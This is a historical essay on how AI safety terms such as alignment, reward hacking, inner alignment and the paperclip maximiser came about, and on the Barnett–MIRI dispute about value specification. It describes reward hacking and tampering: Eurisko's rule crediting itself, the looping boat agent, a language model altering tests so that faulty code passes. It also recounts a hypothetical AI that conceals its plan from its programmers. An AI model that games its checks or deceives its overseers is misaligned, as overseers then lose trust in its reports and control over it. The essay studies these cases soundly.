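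Yudkowsky's example was a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, whichever faction had programmed it. Suppose Dexters build the controller and tell it to keep cars on the right, although driving on the left is safer. If it obeys, some people today would call it aligned with its developers, but by Yudkowsky's 2001 standard it would fall short of perfect Friendliness.

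"Alignment" fits Yudkowsky's earliest writing even less well. In December 1998, someone on a mailing list proposed making sure that AIs would be kind to humans and let them upload their minds into computers. Yudkowsky replied, "No, we would NOT want to make sure of that. It would be immoral." He hoped that an AI would find the correct answers about morality by pure logic, without people building their own assertions into it. A biographer who wrote that Yudkowsky had worked on alignment since the 1990s would credit him with an aim he rejected at the time.

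A historian could accurately write, "In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a design for what he called Friendly AI, an ambitious form of what researchers now call alignment."

### "Reward hacking" for wireheading

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb, scored each one's worth, and could rewrite its own code. One rule soon came close to the highest possible score of 999. Lenat's team found that the rule waited for a valuable new conjecture to appear and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could reach all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, Lenat put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

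Yudkowsky quotes Lenat's account at length and treats the case as an example of wireheading. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which people wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. In Yudkowsky's glossary, a wirehead AI has replaced its goal with "the indicator of success or desirability".

"Reward hacking" became a standard term after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats wireheading as a form of it that is particularly hard to avoid. Another form became familiar the same year through OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded the agent for its score, expecting it to win races. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

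The boat exploited the fact that points were a poor measure of racing, without altering the scoring system. Eurisko's rule falsified the record the program used to calculate its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls interference with the reward process "reward tampering", and excludes cases like the boat's. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that the two problems need different solutions. Developers can address the boat's problem by rewarding something closer to what they want. To prevent tampering, they need a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward, which is roughly what Lenat built.

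The formal definition of reward hacking is very broad. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the proxy reward that developers use with the true reward they care about. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If an agent may adopt any policy, including policies that involve chance, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and so favors no policy over another. By this definition almost every imperfect proxy can be hacked, whereas the wireheading described in 2001 was a much more specific malfunction.

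The modern term also obscures how avoidable Yudkowsky thought wireheading was. He used "wirehead fallacy" for the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above all else. He also attacked a stronger version, in which whatever signals success becomes the real goal of any system. He asked why a mind that was bound to confuse success with its indicator would not then confuse the indicator with its own beliefs about the indicator. His main reply was that an AI would judge possible futures by its current goals. It would therefore think "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!", if it foresaw a future in which its success counter rose uncontrollably while its goals went unmet.

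*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a set of software demonstrations, seems to contradict him. In one, an agent moves around a grid with a special square. The agent can visit this square to alter its own sensors so that they always report the largest reward the program can handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. The accompanying text calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

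The two claims are compatible because they concern different designs. The agent on the grid maximises the signal it receives, so a false signal works as well as a true one. Yudkowsky's AI would pursue some state of the world, which a false signal would not help bring about. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro likewise expected systems to protect themselves against what he called "counterfeit utility".

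Saying that Yudkowsky predicted reward hacking in 2001 leaves out this part of his view and suggests that he foresaw the boat. A better sentence is: "Yudkowsky warned that a badly designed AI might tamper with its own measure of success, which he called wireheading and which researchers now class as a form of reward hacking."

Writers who use the term "reward hacking" should also say which present sense they mean. As *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out, people now use it both for behaviour that training reinforces because the reward was badly specified and for cheating on a task given in a model's instructions. A language model that alters a test so that its faulty program passes is reward hacking in the second sense, whether or not it was ever rewarded for doing so. The wireheading discussions of 2001 are not about either kind of behaviour.

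### "Inner" and "outer" alignment before 2019

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this pair of terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019. They considered a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Outer alignment concerns whether training rewards what the developers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the model's objective matches what training rewarded. The agent that ran past the coin resembles an inner alignment failure, though it may have had only a habit of running right and no objective in this sense. The boat is closer to an outer alignment failure because its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

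The terms outer failure and inner failure both assume a training process. Bostrom had no such process in mind in 2003 when he worried that "a well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The programmers might choose a bad goal, or choose a good one and write code that fails to express it. Choosing a bad goal resembles an outer failure, since people have picked the wrong target. Faulty code may look like an inner failure, because the system ends up with a goal that nobody intended. But a programming error differs from a goal that a system acquires while training rewards it for something else, and it calls for a different remedy. Engineers can find a programming error by reading the code, but they can't identify a trained network's objective that way.

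Yudkowsky described another failure that is easy to misread in the same way. In a "subgoal stomp", something that an AI pursues only as a means overrides the end it was supposed to serve. His example is putting your shoes on before your socks. This system also acts against its designers' purpose, but the fault is in how a designed system ranks or plans its steps, not in a rival goal acquired through training.

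The later terms are still useful because they help readers notice a passage they might otherwise skip. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that evolution has "horrifyingly pragmatic motives", but that these "are nowhere represented in our cognition". Natural selection favoured loyal friends because friendship helped people survive and reproduce, yet people can be true friends without thinking about reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues later used evolution similarly, as an example of one optimising process that produces another with different objectives.

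But Yudkowsky drew a different lesson for AI, arguing that evolution had added selfishness to human minds and that an AI would lack it unless somebody put it in. He told readers not to assume that AIs would resemble evolved creatures, whereas Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might repeat what evolution had done. A historian could write: "In 2001 Yudkowsky already distinguished what evolution selects for from what evolved minds want, but he used the distinction to explain why a designed AI need not be selfish." It would be wrong to write that he had discovered the inner alignment problem.

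It is best to leave both terms out when describing texts about designed goals, and to say instead which mistake the author had in mind. The terms fit Hibbard's proposal better, because he intended to train his machines.

### "AI safety" before there was a field

People wanted AI systems to be safe long before there was a field called AI safety. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop software agents from doing damage, such as deleting files that a user needs, while carrying out a request. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed how to ensure that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence. Here "safely" describes how a machine should work, not a group of researchers.

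"AI safety" became a common name after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in 2016, and in 2017 *AIXIjs* referred to "AI safety research" without explaining the term. Earlier texts used other names. Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" as a new discipline in 2011, and Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, used "AI risk" in 2012.

As with biology in Jardine's account, the date of the name does not establish when the field began. In 2001 the Singularity Institute had a research agenda, and Yudkowsky already wrote of "the field of Friendly AI". But this field consisted of one small institute and the people who discussed its ideas on mailing lists. It had little of what "field" suggests today, such as university posts, specialist conferences and research teams at large companies.

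Yudkowsky also suggested that Eurisko's trouble with its self-promoting rule had arguably marked the dawn of this field. Lenat, however, was studying how a program might make discoveries, and he protected part of the code so that his experiment would work. A present-day writer who calls Yudkowsky an early AI safety researcher treats him as he treated Lenat. Each looks back from a later project, finds an earlier problem that belongs to it, and places the earlier person in a group that did not yet exist.

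"AI safety" is useful as the name of a topic because it helps readers see what Lenat, Weld and Etzioni, and Yudkowsky had in common. Using it as the name of a field implies that they belonged to one community, although they worked on different problems for different reasons. It is accurate to say that Lenat ran into a problem that AI safety researchers now study. Calling him a pioneer of AI safety is true only if it refers to later influence, and a writer would need evidence that later researchers learned from him. Yudkowsky's quotation is a small piece of such evidence.

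### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example in this literature is an AI that turns the world into paperclips. People usually tell it as a story about a foolish instruction. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, for example, introduces it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI and asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky has objected that this misses the point, and LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that he founded, has renamed its entry on the subject "Squiggle Maximizer".

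Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in his 2003 paper, for different purposes. He first uses them to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and could resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom does not say here where the goal comes from, because his argument does not depend on it.

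The second mention comes in a discussion of what might go wrong. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, and no paperclip factories exist before the AI starts building them.

The paper may still have encouraged the story about a foolish instruction. A few lines later, after describing a future that looks attractive but has lost something essential, Bostrom warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". A reader who remembers the paperclips and the warning together could easily combine them into a story about a wish. Bostrom later told a version of that story himself in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages production in a factory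 receives the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips.

In 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned sceptics who imagine that an AI "asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis", a famous problem in mathematics, would convert the solar system into computing material and kill everyone in the process. He thought most such stories of literal-minded obedience projected human ideas onto machines. The idea of a careless request was therefore familiar in these circles before the first known mention of paperclips.

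#### Who used it first?

The earliest known use is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. He described a class of hostile AIs with no admirable qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full moral equipment.

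Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, more than four months after the message. But he must have written the paper some time before the conference, and either man could have heard the example from the other. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclip example. When asked in the MIRI interview who had thought of it, Yudkowsky said, "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. Yudkowsky believes he wrote a fuller version in an earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

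#### What did it originally mean?

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the original meaning in the 2018 interview, fifteen years after the Extropians message. He recalled someone asking what right people have to constrain minds smarter than their own, since whatever such minds create will be very worthwhile. He had answered that he feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function" that happened to be best satisfied by some tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He repeated this account on Twitter that December.

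In the same interview he complained that retelling had distorted the example into a story about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. He said the first advanced AI would come from a research laboratory, where no one would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal and have it keep and carry out that goal, and that the AI would therefore end up doing something random. "Paperclips" stood for anything that would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies.

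He did not use the term "inner alignment", which first appeared the following year. When he complained on Twitter about the same misunderstanding in October 2022, he used the term to explain what he meant.

LessWrong's editors added the later term to the site's account of the example. In September 2020 the entry was still titled *Paperclip Maximizer*. By April 2023 it described an AI that values "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". The list of changes in the Alignment Forum's copy suggests that Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong editor, did most of the rewriting.

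According to the Alignment Forum's edit record, the entry first credited the example to Bostrom, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and finally to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. The editors also added a historical note, which at first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment failure. A later edit changed the note to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. That was a clear improvement, because readers can now see that the claim about 2003 rests on what one of the participants said afterwards.

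Yudkowsky's recollection deserves some weight, since he was there and may well remember an argument he made often. The 2003 message neither confirms nor contradicts it, because it doesn't mention molecular shapes or explain how the AI came to want paperclips. In the 2004 message to SL4, he wrote that someone who wants anything besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like a goal that somebody builds in on purpose. This is weak evidence against his later account, though, because he was arguing about whether distant parts of one AI would come into conflict and had no need to explain where its goal came from.

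Even if Yudkowsky's memory is exact, "inner alignment failure" is more specific than what he recalled in 2018. A random goal could come from training, from a programming error or from an AI that rewrites itself badly, but the modern term covers only goals that come from training. In 2004 he explicitly contrasted his paperclip AI, which calculates utility separately, with reinforcement in neural networks, so he was probably not thinking specifically of a network that learns the wrong objective. He may well have meant the broader point that programmers can fail to give an AI the goal they intend.

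Bostrom's first passage, the Extropians message and Yudkowsky's account of the conversation behind that message all make a simpler point, that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue something people find worthless. The example counters the view that intelligence produces good goals by itself. Yudkowsky was close to that view in 1998, when he hoped an AI would reason its way to the right morality. The point holds whether the example illustrates a bad instruction or a failure of training, so readers who argue only about that question can miss it.

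#### Should historians say "squiggle maximiser"?

The new name, "squiggle maximiser", has an advantage for teaching. It is obvious that nobody would order an AI to make squiggles, so the listener has to ask how an AI could come to want them. Someone who hears of a paperclip maximiser may reasonably reply that nobody would give a powerful AI such an order, and conclude that there is little to worry about.

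Some LessWrong readers objected to the change because they thought the two names stood for different ideas. Although the ideas share an origin, an AI that obeys an order to make ordinary paperclips is not pursuing molecular squiggles. LessWrong's current *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* supports their objection, since it still combines both ideas. Its historical note describes people who intend one goal and get another. But the entry also quotes Bostrom's phrase about paperclip manufacturing facilities and attributes the disaster to nobody having specified human life, learning and joy as goals. That explanation fits an incomplete instruction better than a failure of training.

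The new name is a poor choice for historical writing. Applied to Bostrom's 2003 paper, it replaces his paperclips with molecules and his programmers' mistake with a different kind of failure. The term "paperclip maximiser" does not appear in the paper either, but it is harmless because it describes what Bostrom's AI does without implying how it came to do it.

A historian could accurately write, "In 2003 both Yudkowsky and Bostrom used an AI that makes paperclips to show that a very intelligent system need not have worthwhile goals. Bostrom also used it to illustrate a mistake by programmers. Since 2018 Yudkowsky has said that he meant an AI that ends up with a random goal, and that the story of an AI told to make paperclips is a distortion."

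The table sets each later term beside the wording it would replace:

| Later term | Original wording | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (from about 2014) | "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Also covers an AI that only does a limited task as its developers wish | Acceptable if the writer explains that Friendly AI was more ambitious |
| Reward hacking (from 2016) | "wirehead AI" (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Also covers exploiting a poor measure without tampering with it | Too broad; "tampering with its own measure of success" is closer |
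| Inner and outer alignment (2019) | "a big mistake in designing its goal system" (Bostrom, 2003) | Assumes that the system acquires its goals in training | Avoid for designed goals |
| AI safety (common from about 2016) | "the field of Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Suggests an established research community | Good for the topic, misleading for membership |
| Squiggle maximiser (between 2020 and 2023) | "manufacture as many paperclips as possible" (Bostrom, 2003) | Changes both the product and the cause of the failure | Keep "paperclip" and report the later dispute |

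## Did early authors expect AI to misunderstand human values?

Yudkowsky's complaint that people misremember the paperclip story is part of a larger argument about what he and his colleagues at MIRI thought would go wrong with AI. In many of their stories, a powerful system does exactly what somebody asked, with terrible results. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. Some readers concluded that MIRI had wrongly expected AI to be bad at understanding what people want.

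In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published a more careful criticism. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says several times that MIRI's authors never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He claims instead that they thought specifying those values would be hard, and that GPT-4 suggests it is easier than they thought. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger all replied, but they spent much of their effort on the claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, which Barnett had said he was not making.

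### Understanding, specifying and pursuing

Knowing what someone wants, having a statement that expresses it, and acting on it are separate things. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house, and her executor knows this. If she made her will before the niece was born and never changed it, even an honest executor must follow it, and the house can go to someone else. If the will names the niece but the executor is dishonest, he may sell the house and keep the money.

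An AI system understands human values if it can predict which outcomes people would approve of. Developers have specified those values if they have an explicit way to tell good outcomes from bad, such as a function that scores descriptions of outcomes. A system pursues those values if it acts to bring about good outcomes.

Readers of texts about designed goals can easily confuse specifying a goal with pursuing it, because any mistake in specifying such a goal is also a mistake in what the AI pursues.

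### Barnett's argument and the replies

Barnett starts from MIRI's frequent claim that human values are complex. People care about so many things that any list programmers wrote for an AI would leave something out. But if programmers had a function that could score outcomes about as well as a person can, they could refer the AI to it instead of describing human values themselves. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing such a function. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

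He distinguishes this from understanding because an AI that understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 states its judgements openly. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. (His distinction is a little shaky. People can read GPT-4's answers but not the process that produces them, so developers would still have to find out whether the answers are honest.)

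Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks that getting something into an AI's preferences is much harder than getting it into its predictions, and that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was responding to an argument Barnett had not made.

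Soares also began by looking for the claim Barnett had disowned. After several attempts he found a different one, which Barnett said was closest to what he meant. This claim was that GPT-4 can answer ethical questions without much special effort by its developers, so values may be easier to extract from human data than Soares used to think, which would make it easier to choose a goal for an AI. Soares considered choosing a goal less than a fifth of the whole problem, and he did not think GPT-4 had solved even that part.

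Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He thought this would persuade people more than hearing Yudkowsky and Soares repeat what they used to believe.

The exchange contains three disagreements, and different evidence bears on each:

| Disagreement | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Did MIRI's authors call specifying values a hard part of the problem? | Description | What they wrote at the time |
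| What did they mean by "human values"? | Description, in actors' categories | How they used the phrase and defined related terms |
| Does GPT-4 show that the problem is easier? | Present-based evaluation | How GPT-4 behaves, and an argument connecting this to the problem |

A reader could accept Barnett's description of the texts and reject his evaluation, or the reverse. Soares, for example, could agree that in 2016 he called specifying values hard and still deny that GPT-4 specifies them.

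### What the authors wrote, from 2004 to 2017

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divides Friendly AI into three problems and ranks them by theoretical difficulty. He says that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself is relatively straightforward, choosing "something nice to do with the AI" is about midway in difficulty, and "the hard part" is designing a framework for a goal that does not automatically wipe out humanity. In one example, an AI's goal is defined by a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them, and the AI fills the solar system with records of its own reward. In another, people train an AI to make humans smile, and it acquires a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy.

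Neither of these systems fails because it doesn't understand people. Yudkowsky also ranks choosing a goal below "the hard part", which supports what he said in 2023. But he also warns about builders who lack the understanding "to choose an invariant that does what the programmer thinks it does". The invariant is the goal that stays fixed as the AI changes itself, so this is a worry about specifying the goal. He thought it far beyond hopeless to write an ordinary program that works out what people would want, and planned to teach a generally intelligent AI to work this out.

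The text that people argue about most, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, came three years later. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you point the device at her picture and tell it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. This outcome meets your specification, which left out that you wanted her alive and unhurt.

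The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anything. This counts against citing the essay as evidence that Yudkowsky expected AI to misunderstand people. The mistake is in the wish, which makes the essay a good example for Barnett. But Yudkowsky's conclusion is also about what a wish-granter has to be like. MinibearRex, in *seq rerun the hidden complexity of wishes*, reproduces an old LessWrong wiki summary, according to which a powerful being "must share your entire decision criterion" before you can safely ask it for anything. Sharing a criterion is more than knowing it, so at least one early reader took the essay to be about what the being wants.

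Bensinger granted that the device in the story is bad with language, but said that the argument doesn't depend on this, because a version that could hold a conversation would still need the right goals. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky used the example again in a 2011 paper and explicitly located the problem in the agent's utility function.

A passage from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* is more helpful to his critics. He writes that the "real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully settle. This makes specifying values the central problem. It is also understandable that some people remember MIRI as worrying about comprehension, since when communication fails, someone usually hasn't understood.

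By the mid-2010s, MIRI's authors were explicitly separating the problem of building a system that understands the intended goals from the problem of building one that pursues them. The published version of Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda describes a hypothetical system that is designed to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. They write that it isn't enough to build a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", since people know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. They argue that designers must also deliberately build the system to pursue those goals.

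The same passage also supports Barnett. Soares and Fallenstein call it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can use, even for simple tasks. They expected to get round this by building systems that learn. Programmers can't write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but they can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps a system could learn values in a similar way. Barnett is right that they thought specifying intentions by hand was very hard, but they had already proposed the general kind of solution that he credits to GPT-4.

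Barnett also quotes Soares's claim, in a 2016 paper on value learning, that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Bensinger replied that the context changes the meaning. Soares had been discussing an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its programmers tell it what a diamond is by pointing to the carbon atoms in its model of the world. The AI then learns more physics and starts to describe everything in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its model no longer contains anything labelled "carbon atom", so its goal no longer refers to anything. A goal that points to a person's preferences could break in the same way when the AI improves its model of that person.

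Bensinger has the better reading of this sentence. Soares was asking how to connect an AI's goal to something inside the AI's model, and keep it connected as the model changes. This is a problem of specifying values, but GPT-4's ability to answer moral questions does little to solve it. Soares also warns in the paper's abstract that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them.

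Barnett's case is stronger for *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky 2016), a lecture given at Stanford in May 2016. Its abstract names as a frontier problem whether you could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate" if you could formally specify its preferences. The problem assumes that you can make the agent pursue any preferences you like, so the only difficulty left is knowing which ones to specify.

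Yudkowsky also told a story in the lecture about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. As it grows more capable, it suggests injecting people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce opiates themselves. By now it understands its programmers well enough to know that they would object, so it behaves reassuringly and hides its plan. Better understanding makes this AI more dangerous, but the trouble began when the programmers chose smiles as the goal, and the penalty they added did not fix it.

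In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares used as an example the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, which then floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the system really optimises the result. A page on Arbital, a site for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles on alignment in those years, says that making a nice AI is hard "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

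These passages show that MIRI's authors did not expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and that they said so in print years before GPT-4. They also said repeatedly that specifying values was hard, and often gave this as a reason to worry. It is less clear how large a part of the problem they thought this was. Bensinger recalled in 2023 that MIRI had adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for what would remain to be solved once someone could make an AI reliably maximise diamond. He recalled that they had thought it a "smallish but nontrivial" part. Soares's estimate of less than a fifth also dates from 2023. In his 2017 talk he mentioned both tasks but did not say how much of the problem each made up.

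### When was understanding supposed to arrive?

If programmers have to give an AI its goal before it becomes superintelligent, its later understanding of human values is little help to them. During the dispute, the commenter gallabytes told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it reached superintelligence, or very slightly before. Bensinger confirmed part of this, saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in science generally.

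Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky praised a comment in a discussion that said controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The commenter was arguing that an AI able to understand English would soon be able to control the Earth's destiny. On this view, people would have little time with an AI that understood them but was still too weak to be dangerous. Barnett suggests that this expectation was one reason specifying values looked so difficult.

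Bensinger correctly objected that expecting language to come late differs from thinking that language was a large part of the alignment problem, and he challenged critics to find anyone at MIRI who had said the latter. But an essay he wrote in 2013, before he worked there, shows how the two ideas can be connected. "You have to actually code the seed AI to understand what we mean," he wrote, referring to an early system that will go on to improve itself. Programmers can't tell it to work out what they mean, because it may not yet be able to understand that instruction.

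Bensinger has since said that some of the essay's points seem false or confusing, and the essay doesn't represent MIRI's views. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan was somewhat more hopeful, since he meant to teach a generally intelligent AI to work out what people want. A fair summary is that Yudkowsky and Bensinger expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but did not expect a much weaker and safer system to talk sensibly about them first. This is why both sides can quote real passages. The phrase "understanding was never the obstacle" leaves out the surprise that weaker systems could discuss human values sensibly before a superintelligence existed.

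### Whose judgement counts as "human values"?

Another commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what is good, while MIRI's authors often meant what people would conclude after an idealised process of reflection.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is the main source for the idealised sense. Yudkowsky introduces this sense with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but wouldn't help him, so in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

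Yudkowsky then gives a harder case. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but uses the excuse that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified to remember his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes "human", how we are, from "humane", how we wish we were.

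The proposal extends this from Fred to everybody. An AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes then agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results became too chaotic, he wanted it to stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

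If this is what "human values" means, GPT-4's answers show much less about whether it understands them. It can say what people now think about revenge, but predicting what Fred would think after years of growing wiser is a different task. But many of the disputed examples require only what any sensible adult knows, such as that a rescued mother should be alive and that filling a cauldron should not flood the room.

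The texts use different senses of "human values" and support different historical claims. The 2004 document uses the idealised sense. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that a finite description would be enough for "all the judgments you would make". Barnett takes these to be ordinary judgements already in a person's brain, and Bensinger accepted this reading. The 2008 passage about communication returns to the idealised sense, because Yudkowsky adds that people haven't yet imagined most borderline cases of "good" and would have to argue them out.

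The Arbital pages distinguish two projects. An AI that acts independently for humanity would need something like a complete account of what is good. An AI that does a limited task, such as curing cancer without harming patients, needs to know only enough about values to do the task acceptably. The limited project might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett uses this to argue that GPT-4 matters even if it cannot extrapolate anyone's volition, because MIRI's writers considered the limited project very hard too. This is one of his best points, and replying only that MIRI meant idealised values does not answer it.

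Soares's standard does not quite match either sense. He wanted concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the results would still be good if a very powerful system optimized for them as far as it could. He did not think ordinary people could state such concepts directly, although careful people might be able to point to them indirectly. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed testing a model trained only on data up to the end of 1990 by asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition by themselves.

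### Does GPT-4 show that specifying values is easier?

This is a question of evaluation, and reading the old texts cannot settle it. The weakest objection to Barnett is that people could already ask a human for a judgement about human values. One commenter joked that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Another replied that the person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would know little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system and consulted at every step. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make the model's judgement better than the person's.

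A more serious difficulty is that a scoring function that works well on ordinary cases may be a poor target for a powerful optimiser. Suppose the function is badly wrong about one plan in a million. Someone who tests it on a thousand ordinary plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding an error. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand misjudged plans, and if any of them score higher than the good plans, it will choose one of them. GPT-4's answers to everyday questions are weak evidence of how often this would happen. Soares made much the same point when he said that people's answers to ethical dilemmas do not contain everything that matters.

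Yudkowsky raised another problem in October 2024, when he and Barnett argued again beneath *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He said that nobody can attach an abstract function to an AI, so something physical has to score the outcomes, and the AI may interfere with it. If a person presses a button to approve each outcome, the AI could drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more optimistic about keeping the scorer under control, because he said that checking a plan tends to be easier than producing one and that developers can use other tools to help. He added that his point was only about specifying values, and he thought he could make it without showing that the rest of alignment was easy.

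A commenter in the same discussion explained the role of complexity by separating two arguments. The first is that complex values are hard to point to, so giving them to an AI takes a lot of work. GPT-4 counts against this argument, because a program can now refer to a large body of human judgement with a short instruction. The second is that developers don't know how to direct an AI towards any particular values, so it ends up with whatever values its construction happens to produce, and it is unlikely to arrive at something as complicated as human values by chance. GPT-4's answers are not evidence against this second argument.

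Another participant replied that complexity adds little to the argument from chance. If it takes *N* bits to specify a set of values, a random string of that length has a probability of 1/2<sup>*N*</sup> of being the right one. That is less than one in a million at only 20 bits, and even a crude definition of "human" would take far more. So if AI got its values by chance, getting simple values right would be nearly as hopeless as getting complex ones right. Complexity makes a noticeable difference only if developers have some control over the result but not enough.

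The reply is convincing but awkward for both sides. GPT-4 is good news about the problem the old stories illustrated if complexity mainly made values hard to specify. It is less relevant if the danger was always that nobody can direct an AI's goals, but then stories about badly worded wishes were an odd way to explain that danger. In 2023, Soares gave a reason for using such stories. He said he usually began with how fragile values are because most audiences need that step first, and went on to other difficulties later.

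A year after his original post, Barnett restated his view, this time writing about a common belief among people on LessWrong around 2015, not specifically about MIRI. He also emphasised that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the AI in older stories follows a flawed goal to its logical extreme. This is easier to check than the claim about a value function, and it counts against using the literal-minded genie as a picture of language models like GPT-4. But it is a different claim, since it concerns what models do as well as what developers can specify. It also needs evidence about what people on LessWrong believed, which quotations from three MIRI authors can't supply.

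### The authors as witnesses

Yudkowsky told Barnett that if someone concludes by "clever textual close reading" that he once expected a superintelligence not to understand people, they have reached a contradiction and should start again. He was treating his memory as more reliable than any interpretation of his words. This is reasonable for some questions. He knows things about his earlier beliefs that he never wrote down, and a reader who finds a surprising belief in an old essay should consider whether they misread it.

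But Yudkowsky gave this account in 2023, after GPT-4 had made the question embarrassing, and people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. A historian therefore looks for evidence from before GPT-4. There is plenty about whether early authors expected AI to understand human values, including the abstract of Soares's paper and the research agenda, so Yudkowsky's testimony only confirms what those documents show. A historian has to rely much more on recollections to judge how small a part of the problem specifying values was supposed to be, and should treat them with more caution there.

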